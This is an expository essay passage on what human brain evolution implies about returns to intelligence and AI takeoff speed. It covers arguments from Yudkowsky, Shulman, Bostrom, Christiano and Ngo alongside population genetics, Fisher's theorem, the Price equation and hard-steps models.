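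But A and c probably changed too. Tools and language make intelligence more useful, which raises A, and cooking makes food easier to digest, which lowers c. If A doubles or c halves, the brain doubles in size even with logarithmic returns. The growth of the hominin brain is therefore evidence that extra brain was still worth having, but it is little evidence of how quickly the value of extra brain was falling.

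Yudkowsky makes a stronger case for a more modest conclusion, that each gain in ability need not require many times more computing than the last. *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Australopithecus* without a hundredfold increase in brain size, and the mathematician John von Neumann far outperformed an average scientist without a brain even twice as large. The fourfold growth in brain size is not clearly a limit either. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which might have stopped brains from growing further even if a larger brain would have been much more capable. However, some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky infers that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in the recent past, when they may even have shrunk.

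### One species far ahead

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns to intelligence had diminished steeply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have mostly caught up. If complex grammar was much harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, for instance, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve the protolanguage while hominins were evolving the grammar. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has poisons so much better than the rest that it has taken over, whereas humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence.

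This would be strong evidence if the other species had been under similar selection, but they may not have been. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano attributes the gap between chimpanzees and humans to a difference in what selection was favouring. The most intelligent species can also remove its rivals. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have firmly occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and that all other hominins are extinct. Neanderthals were at least close competitors until they disappeared. If this pattern is typical, a civilisation will usually find no equals on its own planet, even where intelligence like its own evolves easily.

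The gap also looks larger than the difference between individual brains, because people inherit knowledge as well as genes. Yudkowsky accepts that the more of the moon landing we credit to writing and a large population, the less we can credit to better brains.

### The arithmetic of a single mutation

Yudkowsky's most general defence is a lower bound, which he takes from population genetics. A new mutation starts in one individual, and even a useful one usually disappears by chance, because its first few carriers may die young or have no children. Suppose the mutation raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction s. The chance that it eventually spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation, is about 2s. If it succeeds, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. For a population of 500,000 the natural logarithm of N is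 about 13.1, which gives these results:

| Fitness advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 262,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation with a smaller fitness advantage spreads more slowly and is more likely to vanish. If later improvements to hominin brains had brought almost no advantage, hardly any would have spread and the brain would have stopped evolving. It did not stop, so Yudkowsky concludes that the fitness returns on each successful mutation cannot have fallen very far.

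The formula limits how far the advantages of mutations could have declined, but only loosely. Hominins split from the chimpanzee line roughly six million years ago, and according to the formula a mutation needs an advantage of only about 0.011 per cent to reach fixation in that time. Typical advantages could have fallen a hundredfold, from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent, and still have been large enough. Such a decline would have slowed the spread of each mutation a hundredfold, and the brain-size record shows no comparable slowdown. But that evidence against a steep decline comes from the fossil record, which is uncertain, and the mathematics adds little to it.

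A more serious problem is that the bound applies to fitness returns, whereas a forecast about machines depends on cognitive returns. Suppose an early mutation adds one unit of problem-solving ability when each unit brings 1 per cent more offspring. A later mutation adds only a tenth of a unit, but by then each unit brings 10 per cent more offspring. Both mutations give a 1 per cent advantage, so they spread equally fast, even though the later one adds a tenth as much ability. The bound is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing cognitive returns, unless the fitness value of problem-solving ability stayed about the same.

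The formula also describes one new mutation at a time, while selection on a trait such as brain size can act on thousands of existing variants at once. Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome affect a trait equally, and that at each of them half the copies in the population are the version that raises the trait. If selection increases that share from 50 to 51 per cent everywhere, the trait's average rises by about 0.9 standard deviations of its genetic variation, even though no variant is close to fixation and each may have had only a tiny advantage. Over hundreds of thousands of generations, however, new mutations have to replenish the supply of variants, and Yudkowsky's arithmetic applies to those mutations.

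Yudkowsky also describes a constraint on how fast complex structures can evolve. If variant B is useful only to individuals who also have variant A, then A has to become common before selection can strongly favor B, and a variant that depends on both will take even longer to spread. He thinks this explains why a human brain still looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Even very intense selection could not have produced a mostly new organ in a few hundred thousand generations.

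### Stronger selection, choosy mates and brain volume

Elapsed time is a fair measure of the amount of selection only if selection was steady, and Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly was not. The better brain is more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions. As hominins did more with their brains, differences in brains presumably explained more of the variation in who survived and had children. If the pace of improvement doubled while selection on brains became ten times stronger, each unit of selection produced only a fifth as much improvement as before.

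Yudkowsky replies that increasing selection explains why the brain-size curve bends upwards, and that once this is accounted for, the returns could easily be linear. He argues that anyone claiming steeply diminishing returns would have to assume a great deal of extra selection and still satisfy the lower bound. This makes linear returns a simple reading of the record, but the bound is loose enough to allow others. Nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on brains in *Homo erectus*, so nobody can plot brain size against selection.

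Sexual selection poses a different problem. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer, a tiny cognitive advantage can lead to many extra children. Yudkowsky concedes that a machine working on a scientific problem would not gain such disproportionate returns from being slightly better. The same is true of contests for status or political power, where beating a rival matters more than the margin. He says that estimates of the returns to intelligence should be lowered to the extent that such competition drove human evolution. That extent is hard to determine because fossils do not show how hominins chose their mates.

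Yudkowsky's use of brain volume is probably the weakest part of his case, because volume is also a poor measure of ability. He believes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, the ways its neurons process information. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, he argues, the change would have happened much faster, because selection can quickly alter the size of an organ. If so, a graph of volume tracks the less important part of the change. His energy argument connects the two, since better algorithms can make a larger brain worthwhile, but it gives only the direction of the effect, not its magnitude.

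Evidence from living people does not close the gap. In an online discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman cites a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive performance, so genetic differences in volume account statistically for only about 6 per cent of the genetic differences in performance.

### Why large brains pay in so few niches

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the 2012 paper, gave his own version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Yudkowsky emphasises algorithms, but Shulman thinks scale explains much of what is different about humans. He describes humans as having a scaled-up primate brain, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and an unusually long childhood in which to learn. This raises the question of why so few animals have scaled up their brains if it works so well.

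He answers that a large brain has to learn before it is useful, and most animals do not live long enough. Suppose half of a population of small mammals dies every three months. Half of the newborns reach three months, but only one in 1,024 reaches 30 months. A species that extended its childhood from three months to 30 would lose nearly all of its young before they could use what they had learned. A large species with few predators would lose a much smaller share of its young during a longer childhood.

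Hominins had that advantage, and they also entered a niche in which brains became more valuable. A child who grows up among people with language and tools can learn far more than it could discover alone. Other primates also invent techniques. Some use sticks to fish for termites, and capuchin monkeys smash clams open with rocks, but they do not actively teach each other, so they easily lose what they have learned. At some point human groups began to gain techniques faster than they lost them. This progress could still reverse. The small, isolated population of Tasmania, for example, lost some of its fishing techniques. Where technology accumulated, it supported larger populations and created more uses for intelligence, so the benefits of larger brains came to outweigh their drawbacks.

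Shulman thinks the advantages and disadvantages of greater intelligence nevertheless remained closely balanced. Infectious disease and famine killed a large share of people for most of history, so the energy spent on the brain might otherwise have kept someone alive. Each generation also brings new harmful mutations, and selection most quickly removes those that reduce fitness the most. If resistance to malaria matters more to fitness than a slight gain in hunting skill, mutations that slightly impair the brain will linger.

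In a rough calculation he gives Patel, doubling the brain's size would raise its energy use from 20 to 40 per cent of what the whole body now uses. He uses the modest correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among living people to estimate that this would add about two standard deviations of ability, or 30 IQ points. The estimate extends the correlation far beyond the normal range of brain sizes, so the figure is not very reliable. But 30 extra points plausibly would not have helped a forager enough to make up for needing a fifth more food every day.

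If Shulman is right, brain size mostly followed changes in how much a brain contributed to fitness. That weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the pace of evolution, since brains may have grown slowly because the niche changed slowly, not because better algorithms took time to evolve. But on Shulman's account, large brains are rare because the extra ability they provide rarely outweighs their drawbacks in the wild. They could therefore be rare even if cognitive returns are high, which gives Yudkowsky's conclusion a different kind of support.

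Neuron counts suggest one reason why primates in particular could evolve larger brains. Shulman draws on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in many species. Brain mass rises roughly with the number of neurons to the power 1.6 among rodents, but to the power 1.1 among primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's weighs 76, yet the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex. Birds also pack their neurons densely. Shorter distances between neurons also let signals cross the brain sooner. Primates and birds therefore seem to have evolved a way to add neurons with less extra brain mass, and the mass per neuron did not rise much as primate brains grew. The counts do not measure how much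 ability each additional neuron contributed.

It remains unclear why elephants have not evolved a cortex with as many neurons as ours. Their brains have about three times as many neurons as human brains, but 98 per cent of those are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk, and their cortex has only about a third as many as the human cortex. Elephants should be able to supply energy to a larger cortex more easily than humans can, because they weigh about 40 times as much. If energy use rises with the three-quarter power of body mass, an elephant has about 16 times as much energy available. Shulman suggests in his discussion with Yudkowsky that intelligence might add four to ten times less to the fitness of such animals than to that of humans. That difference is too small to fully offset the elephant's 16-fold energy advantage, and Shulman says he does not find the explanations fully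 satisfying.

### Evidence from a planet with observers

Everyone who studies the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where it evolved, so Earth is a biased sample. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, which is decent evidence that it is not extraordinarily hard to evolve, because people could have lived on a planet without sonar and noticed its absence. The evolution of intelligence on Earth does not provide the same kind of evidence, because a planet without intelligence would have had nobody to notice.

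Imagine a galaxy with a million planets that have life. On the "easy" hypothesis, human-level intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, which gives 100,000 civilisations. On the "hard" hypothesis, it evolves on one in 100,000, which gives ten. On either hypothesis, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. Suppose someone in one of these civilisations at first thought the two hypotheses equally likely. Should discovering that her species evolved change her mind?

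Philosophers disagree, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two main rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as members of evolved civilisations. Every member of that class sees that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so the odds stay even. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy hypothesis implies 10,000 times as many civilisations, so if they are equally populous, the odds become 10,000 to 1 in its favour.

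Shulman and Bostrom's own version of the hard hypothesis puts the chance that intelligence evolves at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet with life. The Self-Indication Assumption favours easy evolution so heavily that no realistic evidence from biology could outweigh it. Many people will think this is too strong a conclusion to draw from so little evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. Its support for easy evolution is limited, however, because if intelligence evolved very quickly and almost everywhere, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of other civilisations. The assumption therefore favours intelligence that evolves fairly often but takes a few billion years.

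Those who use the Self-Sampling Assumption need evidence that would look different if intelligence were hard to evolve. Convergent evolution is one source, as it is for sonar, because humans could have existed without octopuses, crows or elephants. If the change from a worm-like nervous system to complex learning and tool use had required extraordinary luck, people should expect to find it only in their own ancestry, but it happened several times. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

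Shulman lists three ways to interpret the convergent evolution of intelligence in animals such as crows and octopuses. Human-level intelligence may also evolve easily, or there may be a very hard step between crows and humans. The luck may also have come earlier, if the common ancestor of all these animals happened to have a kind of nervous system that could be extended. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. It is also possible that the brains of crows and octopuses cannot be scaled up to human level, much as a good chess program cannot easily take on other tasks. Convergence is therefore good evidence about the evolution of intelligence up to the level of crows, but Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about its evolution beyond that level.

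### Hard steps and their timing

The timing of human evolution bears on that last stretch. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that human evolution depended on one or more "hard steps", necessary changes that we would expect to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example in which many people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed. Those people spent about the same time, on average, on each of the three hardest locks, because anyone who needed more than the hour for one of them failed, and this would be true even if one of those locks took a million years on average.

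Hard steps should therefore fall at roughly even intervals over a planet's habitable lifetime, however hard each one is. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) shows that if there are n hard steps, the expected time of step m is m/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. If Earth stays habitable for about 5.7 billion years, humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through, which fits four steps with humans as the last. The average interval between steps is then more than a billion years.

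Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the split from the chimpanzee line. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to contain a hard step at all. Whether that is right depends on when the step first became possible. Watson's model with four steps gives a rough probability that the last one would be complete within a given time of becoming possible, among planets where all four succeed:

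| When the step became possible | Time until humans | Probability of a wait that short |
|---|---|---|
| At the split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.4% |
| When many vertebrate lineages began to evolve large brains | 34 million years | 2.4% |
| Soon after complex animals appeared | 500 million years | 31% |

The origin of humans is unlikely to have been a hard step if only an ape-like animal could have taken it, but if any complex animal could have, the wait was long, which fits a hard step well. Watson counts it as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. But most of the highly intelligent vertebrates that Mussini identified evolved within the past 34 million years. This suggests that the step became possible much later than Watson assumes, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

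In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, the geobiologist Daniel Mills and his colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter assumed that nothing in particular had delayed human evolution, so it would have happened much earlier if it were easy. Mills and his colleagues reply that for most of Earth's history the surface may have been unfit for humans and for some of the steps that led to them, such as the evolution of complex cells and animals. Each step may have become likely once the environment allowed it, which would explain why humans appeared so late.

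Mills and colleagues also doubt that events which seem unique were improbable, since other lineages may have done the same thing and then died out. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria more than a billion years ago. This long seemed to be a unique event, until biologists recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. Similarly, several hominins may have evolved human-like intelligence before one of them drove the others to extinction. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

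Watson accepts part of the criticism and adds delays to his model. If the Earth needed a total of about 1.5 billion years to change after earlier steps, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three, one of which is still the origin of humans. He proposes a test using the atmospheres of planets around other stars. He thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, so he expects oxygen-rich atmospheres with signs of life to be very rare, whereas they should be common if there are no hard steps. Telescopes may eventually settle how rare these atmospheres are, but that would leave the human step open, since human intelligence could be hard to evolve even if photosynthesis is easy.

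The observer selection effect weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it weakens the existence proof. Shulman and Bostrom's analysis allows for a few lucky steps, but not hundreds or thousands. If hominin brains improved through a long series of small changes, luck cannot have sped up the whole series, though it could have provided one decisive change.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose that language was such a change. They argue that the history of life contains two exceptionally hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. Crossing either one requires a code, an interpreter for it, and feedback that keeps the two matched, all developing together. For example, the ability to speak words and the ability to understand them are each useless without the other. In their game-theoretic analysis, such a transition may follow a narrow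 path from which small disturbances push a population away. This is a conjecture, and it does not include an estimate of how long language should take to evolve. A language could also grow one word at a time, with each new word useful to people who already share the others, although that would not explain how the first symbols arose.

If language was the decisive change, then steady growth in brain size is a poor guide to future returns, because the most important improvement could happen only once. Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection. Speech lets knowledge accumulate from person to person, and the first small amount of accumulation might multiply what a population can do by more than all later improvements in sharing. He replies that humans may be barely past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since they still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another. He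 also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, if the main benefit came from crossing the threshold. The gains from printing are evidence that sharing knowledge more efficiently still brings benefits. But the people who made those gains had much the same brains as their ancestors, so printing is not evidence about the returns to a better brain.

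## The objection that evolution optimises no single quantity

Yudkowsky treats hominin evolution somewhat like a research programme, with selection as the input and better brains as the output. Many critics reply that selection was not directed at brains in particular. The weaker version of their objection is that natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, and intelligence is just one of many traits that sometimes do. The stronger version is that natural selection does not reliably maximise anything, not even fitness.

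Few people dispute the weak form, and it fits the lack of any sustained rise in relative brain size in most groups of mammals. But a forecaster could reply that fitness always rises and intelligence usually increases it, so intelligence should rise as a by-product. The strong form of the objection is that fitness does not always rise.

Biologists disagree about that premise. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes ecology textbooks that assume selection maximises fitness, and contrasts them with population geneticists, most of whom doubt the assumption can be justified. He also separates claims that people often confuse. "Fitness" may mean a population's average fitness or how close each individual comes to the best traits available to it. In either case, one can claim that evolution moves towards a maximum or that it comes to rest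 at one.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The claim that average fitness rises draws support from what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, in 1930, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The theorem states that the rate of increase in a population's average fitness equals the population's additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely individuals differ and cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that average fitness can never fall. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts that the theorem came to typify the idea that selection dominates evolution and optimises fitness.

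Selection raises average fitness if fitness depends on a single gene, mating is random, and no type's fitness depends on how common it is. But in 1964 Moran constructed a model with two genes in which average fitness falls and the population settles well away from any maximum. This happens because sexual reproduction gives children new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent in one combination can harm a child in another. Selection favours genes that help their present carriers, regardless of the combinations those genes will end up in later.

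In 1972 the geneticist George Price reconciled the theorem with the counterexamples by showing that Fisher's mathematics was sound but covered only part of the change in average fitness. Fisher gave each allele, or version of a gene, an "average effect", which is roughly how much fitness would change if a random individual had one more copy of it. The theorem gives the change in average fitness that would result if selection made some alleles more common while every average effect stayed the same. The average effects often change too, sometimes because of selection itself, and the theorem leaves out the resulting change in fitness.

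Fisher knew that there was another part. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a neglected equation that Fisher published ten pages after the theorem:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is average fitness, measured as the birth rate minus the death rate. W, the theorem's contribution, is the additive genetic variance in fitness. D is the rate at which a deteriorating environment lowers fitness, and the last term, in which C is a constant, represents the effects of crowding. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, M is zero, and it can stay at zero only if W equals D. Selection then improves the population in every generation, and the changing environment cancels the improvement. Selection can therefore be what Grafen calls an "improving process" without producing a long-term rise in fitness.

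### The Price equation

Price is also responsible for a more general equation, which separates selection from everything else that can change a population. Let z be an individual's value for some trait, and let v be its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The change in the trait's average from one generation to the next is

change in average z = Cov(v, z) + E(v × Δz)

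Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with higher values of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents, weighted here by each parent's number of offspring. *Price's equation made clear* calls the two terms selection and transmission. Selection is the change that comes from some individuals leaving more descendants than others, and transmission is all other change.

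Suppose half the parents in a population score 90 on a test and have one child each, while the other half score 110 and have three each. For simplicity, assume each child has one parent. If children copied their parents' scores exactly, the average would rise from 100 to 105, so selection contributes 5 points. Suppose instead that the children of low scorers average 95 and those of high scorers average 105. Imperfect transmission then reduces the gain by 2.5 points, and the children average 102.5. The breeder's equation gives the same gain by multiplying the selection differential of 5 by the heritability of 0.5. If worse schooling also lowers every child's score by 3 points, the average falls to 99.5, even though selection still favours higher scores.

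The equation holds for any trait in any population, whether the trait is increasing or decreasing, because it is an accounting identity. A forecaster therefore cannot use it to predict whether the covariance between intelligence and fitness will be positive next year or a million years from now.

### How selection can lower average fitness

Average fitness can fall even when offspring copy their parents perfectly and the outside world stays the same. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how. Suppose individuals meet in pairs at random, and each either cooperates or defects. Each has 3 offspring if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

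If a fraction p of the population cooperates, a cooperator has 3p offspring on average and a defector has 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The defector always has 1 + p more.

| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 (a single newcomer) | 3 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 0% | 0 (a single newcomer) | 1 | 1 |

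Selection favours the fitter type at every step, so defectors take over, and average fitness falls from 3 to 1. Fisher's theorem holds throughout. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* divides the change in average fitness into two sums, one from changes in how common each type is and the other from changes in the types' own fitness. Only the first is tied to the variance in fitness. When half the population cooperates, only a third of the next generation does. At the old payoffs, this shift would raise average fitness from 2.25 to 2.5, exactly the gain the theorem predicts. But everyone now meets more defectors, so cooperators get 1, defectors get 2.33, and average fitness falls to 1.89. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch describes selection as pushing a population uphill while also changing the hill's shape.

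Intelligence could spread in the same way. Suppose a larger brain uses a lot of energy and is useful only for outwitting other members of the species. Individuals with larger brains would outcompete the rest until everyone had one. Nobody would then have an advantage, and everyone would need more food. Intelligence would have risen while average fitness fell. So the strong form of the objection shows that a forecaster cannot infer rising intelligence from rising fitness and would have to argue for it directly, but it does not by itself show that intelligence will stop growing.

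### Defences of a qualified maximisation principle

Some biologists think the critics have drawn the wrong lesson from examples like this one. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses a similar case, in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but leave everyone worse off as they spread. He argues that this rise in selfishness is what we should expect if individuals strive to maximise their own fitness. On his reading, the counterexamples refute the old belief that adaptation works for the good of the species. In game theory terms, a population of defectors is at a Nash equilibrium, where each individual is doing as well as it can given what the others do.

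Gardner's principle needs an amendment for relatives, because an animal can spread its genes by helping its kin. Biologists therefore use inclusive fitness. This removes from an individual's fitness the effects of other individuals' actions, and adds the effects of its own actions on others, weighted by how closely related they are. Selection favours helping when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the relatedness, is greater than the helper's own reproductive loss. For example, if an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister, whose relatedness is one half, can raise three more, the benefit counts as 1.5 and selection favours the help. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody has proved in a fully general model that organisms maximise this quantity. They defend it on the grounds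 that social biology would be more or less impossible without it.

Grafen has also tried to justify the principle more rigorously, in what he calls the Formal Darwinism project. He proved links between changes in gene frequencies and the choices of an imaginary agent trying to maximise its fitness. One is that if every individual already has the best available traits, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would do better. He concluded that biologists should generally expect something close to fitness maximisation.

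Birch thinks this overstates what Grafen proved, and sickle-cell anaemia shows why. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele are protected from it, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose people with no copies have 80 per cent of the fitness of those with one, and people with two copies have 20 per cent. Selection then stops changing the population when the allele makes up a fifth of all copies of the gene, even though only 32 per cent of newborns have the fittest combination. Another 64 per cent are unprotected, and 4 per cent have the disease.

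Grafen's links survive this case only because he defines equilibrium differently. By his definition, the resting population is not at equilibrium, because people differ in fitness. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would count as at equilibrium, even though half of its children would have two copies or none. Grafen has acknowledged that such cases cast doubt on what the links mean. In his later article, Birch allows a more sympathetic reading, in which Grafen has found a special kind of equilibrium where traits are optimal. Whether evolution tends to reach equilibria of this kind remains open.

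The philosopher Samir Okasha takes a position between the two. In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, he argues that selection moves populations towards higher average fitness only under particular conditions, and that Fisher's theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimises. He had earlier suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment, where an allele's environment includes the other genes around it. Birch replies that where genes interact, selection cannot act in a constant environment of that kind, because selection itself changes which genes are common. If Birch is right, the suggested principle holds only in simple cases, where it was not in dispute.

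Some of the obstacles may disappear over time. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, because a new mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. At the final stop, each individual's traits would be the best response to everyone else's. Birch points out that a population reaches that stop only if the right mutations occur and the conditions of selection stay the same for long enough. He cites the biologists Eshel and Feldman, who do not expect long-term optima in a newly colonised niche.

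Hominins were in such a niche. If tools, language and cooking kept changing which mental abilities were useful, hominin brains had less time to settle at an optimum than the wings of a bird that has lived in much the same way for ten million years. Birch proposes that researchers stop looking for a universal principle and show, trait by trait, that the conditions for optimisation held. Nobody has done that for human intelligence. Even if someone did, the result would concern how well the human brain promoted its owners' fitness, not how well it solves problems.

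### Selection on several traits at once

Selection can favour intelligence directly and still reduce it. Genes usually affect more than one trait, and when two traits are genetically correlated, selection on one also changes the other. The one-trait breeder's equation leaves out this effect, so it cannot show such a decline.

The form for several traits follows from Price's covariance. Gardner explains that natural selection changes the average of any heritable character by the covariance between that character and relative fitness. Suppose relative fitness rises in a straight line with each of two traits. Let β₁ and β₂ be the selection gradients, meaning the gain in relative fitness from one more unit of each trait when the other trait stays the same. The covariance then splits into two parts, one for each trait:

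change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

G₁₁ is the additive genetic variance of the first trait, and G₁₂ is the genetic covariance between the two traits. Each additional trait adds a term to the sum.

Let the first trait be problem-solving ability and the second be resistance to infection, and suppose that genes which improve one tend to weaken the other. These numbers are invented. The variance of the first trait is 0.5, the covariance is −0.3, and the selection gradients are 0.2 for problem-solving and 0.4 for resistance. The change in problem-solving ability is then

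0.5 × 0.2 + (−0.3) × 0.4 = 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02

Problem-solving ability falls slightly in each generation, even though cleverer individuals leave more offspring than less clever ones who are equally healthy. If resistance also has a variance of 0.5, it rises by 0.14. Together, the two changes raise relative fitness by about 5 per cent before any environmental change, so Fisher's theorem holds here too, even though intelligence declines.

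The correlation can also be positive. If the same genes improved both traits, with a covariance of +0.3, problem-solving ability would rise by 0.12 per generation even if it made no difference to survival. An increase in intelligence therefore does not prove that selection favoured it.

A forecaster who extrapolates an evolutionary trend in intelligence has to assume that the selection gradients and genetic covariances will stay roughly the same. But selection itself changes the genetic variances and covariances, and a new disease or food source can change a gradient within a generation.

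### Chimpanzees and a change in selection pressure

Christiano used this dependence on circumstances to explain the most striking fact in the evolutionary case, the sudden advance of humans. He was writing about the speed of AI "takeoff", meaning how abruptly AI's effects will go from modest to enormous. Some of his opponents reasoned that chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft, so a small improvement to an AI might likewise make an enormous difference. Christiano expected a more gradual change, in which the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

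Christiano set out his reply in a 2018 essay, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo 2020) quotes at length. He argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, and that the skills they needed overlapped only a little with the skills for those activities. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at building on one another's knowledge, but would have brought too little benefit at the time to be selected for. Selection cannot favour a skill for its value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even if their group benefits enormously.

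As a species and its surroundings change, selection can quickly start to favour a skill that previously did not affect fitness. The several-trait equation represents this as a change in a gradient. If the gradient for cultural learning goes from 0 to 0.4 and the genetic variance is 0.5, the trait starts to rise by 0.2 per generation, even without a new kind of brain. Christiano claims more generally that optimisation produces gradual progress on the quantity it targets, while other quantities can jump. He expected the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly because developers will be selecting for it the whole time.

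Christiano also noted a limit on how much the human case can show about intelligence. Suppose a sudden human advance had a probability of at least one half even if intelligence itself improves smoothly, because selection pressures might well have shifted. If intelligence improves in jumps, the probability was at most one, so observing the advance favours jumps by no more than two to one. Someone who began with even odds should then be no more than about 67 per cent confident in jumps. If a shift in selection had only a one in ten chance of producing the advance, the limit would be ten to one, so the limit depends heavily on how plausible such a shift was beforehand.

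Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, accepts that the argument has some force but doubts two of its steps. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems.

Ngo considers three explanations for why chimpanzees and other animals lack advanced culture. He gives 45 per cent to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, and 15 per cent to the possibility that such skills are too complex for an animal without more general ability. He gives the remaining 40 per cent to the idea that culture is not very useful until an animal is already close to human in other ways. For example, if each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes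 through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, and the jump would come from how copying works rather than from a change in selection. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought accurate copying mattered more where some skills depend on others.

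His doubts about developers are more original. People overlook important ideas too, and AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finds it. Developers also train modern AI systems to score well on some measurable task, rather than designing them in detail, and hope that the resulting skills will be useful elsewhere. Ngo calls the gap between what developers want and what training actually rewards "capabilities misspecification". To the extent that this gap exists, AI training is like chimpanzee evolution, and usefulness could jump because training was not selecting for exactly what developers wanted.

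In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a commenter, Rohin, replied that Ngo had misread the argument as a claim that evolution is a poor optimiser. He wrote that the point is that "evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He compared evolution to a physicist who learns abstract algebra quickly when he first needs it. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps only because he had been studying physics until then. Rohin suggested dropping words such as "trying" and asking only what selection favours. On that view, it does not matter whether developers are clever, as long as they keep selecting for usefulness.

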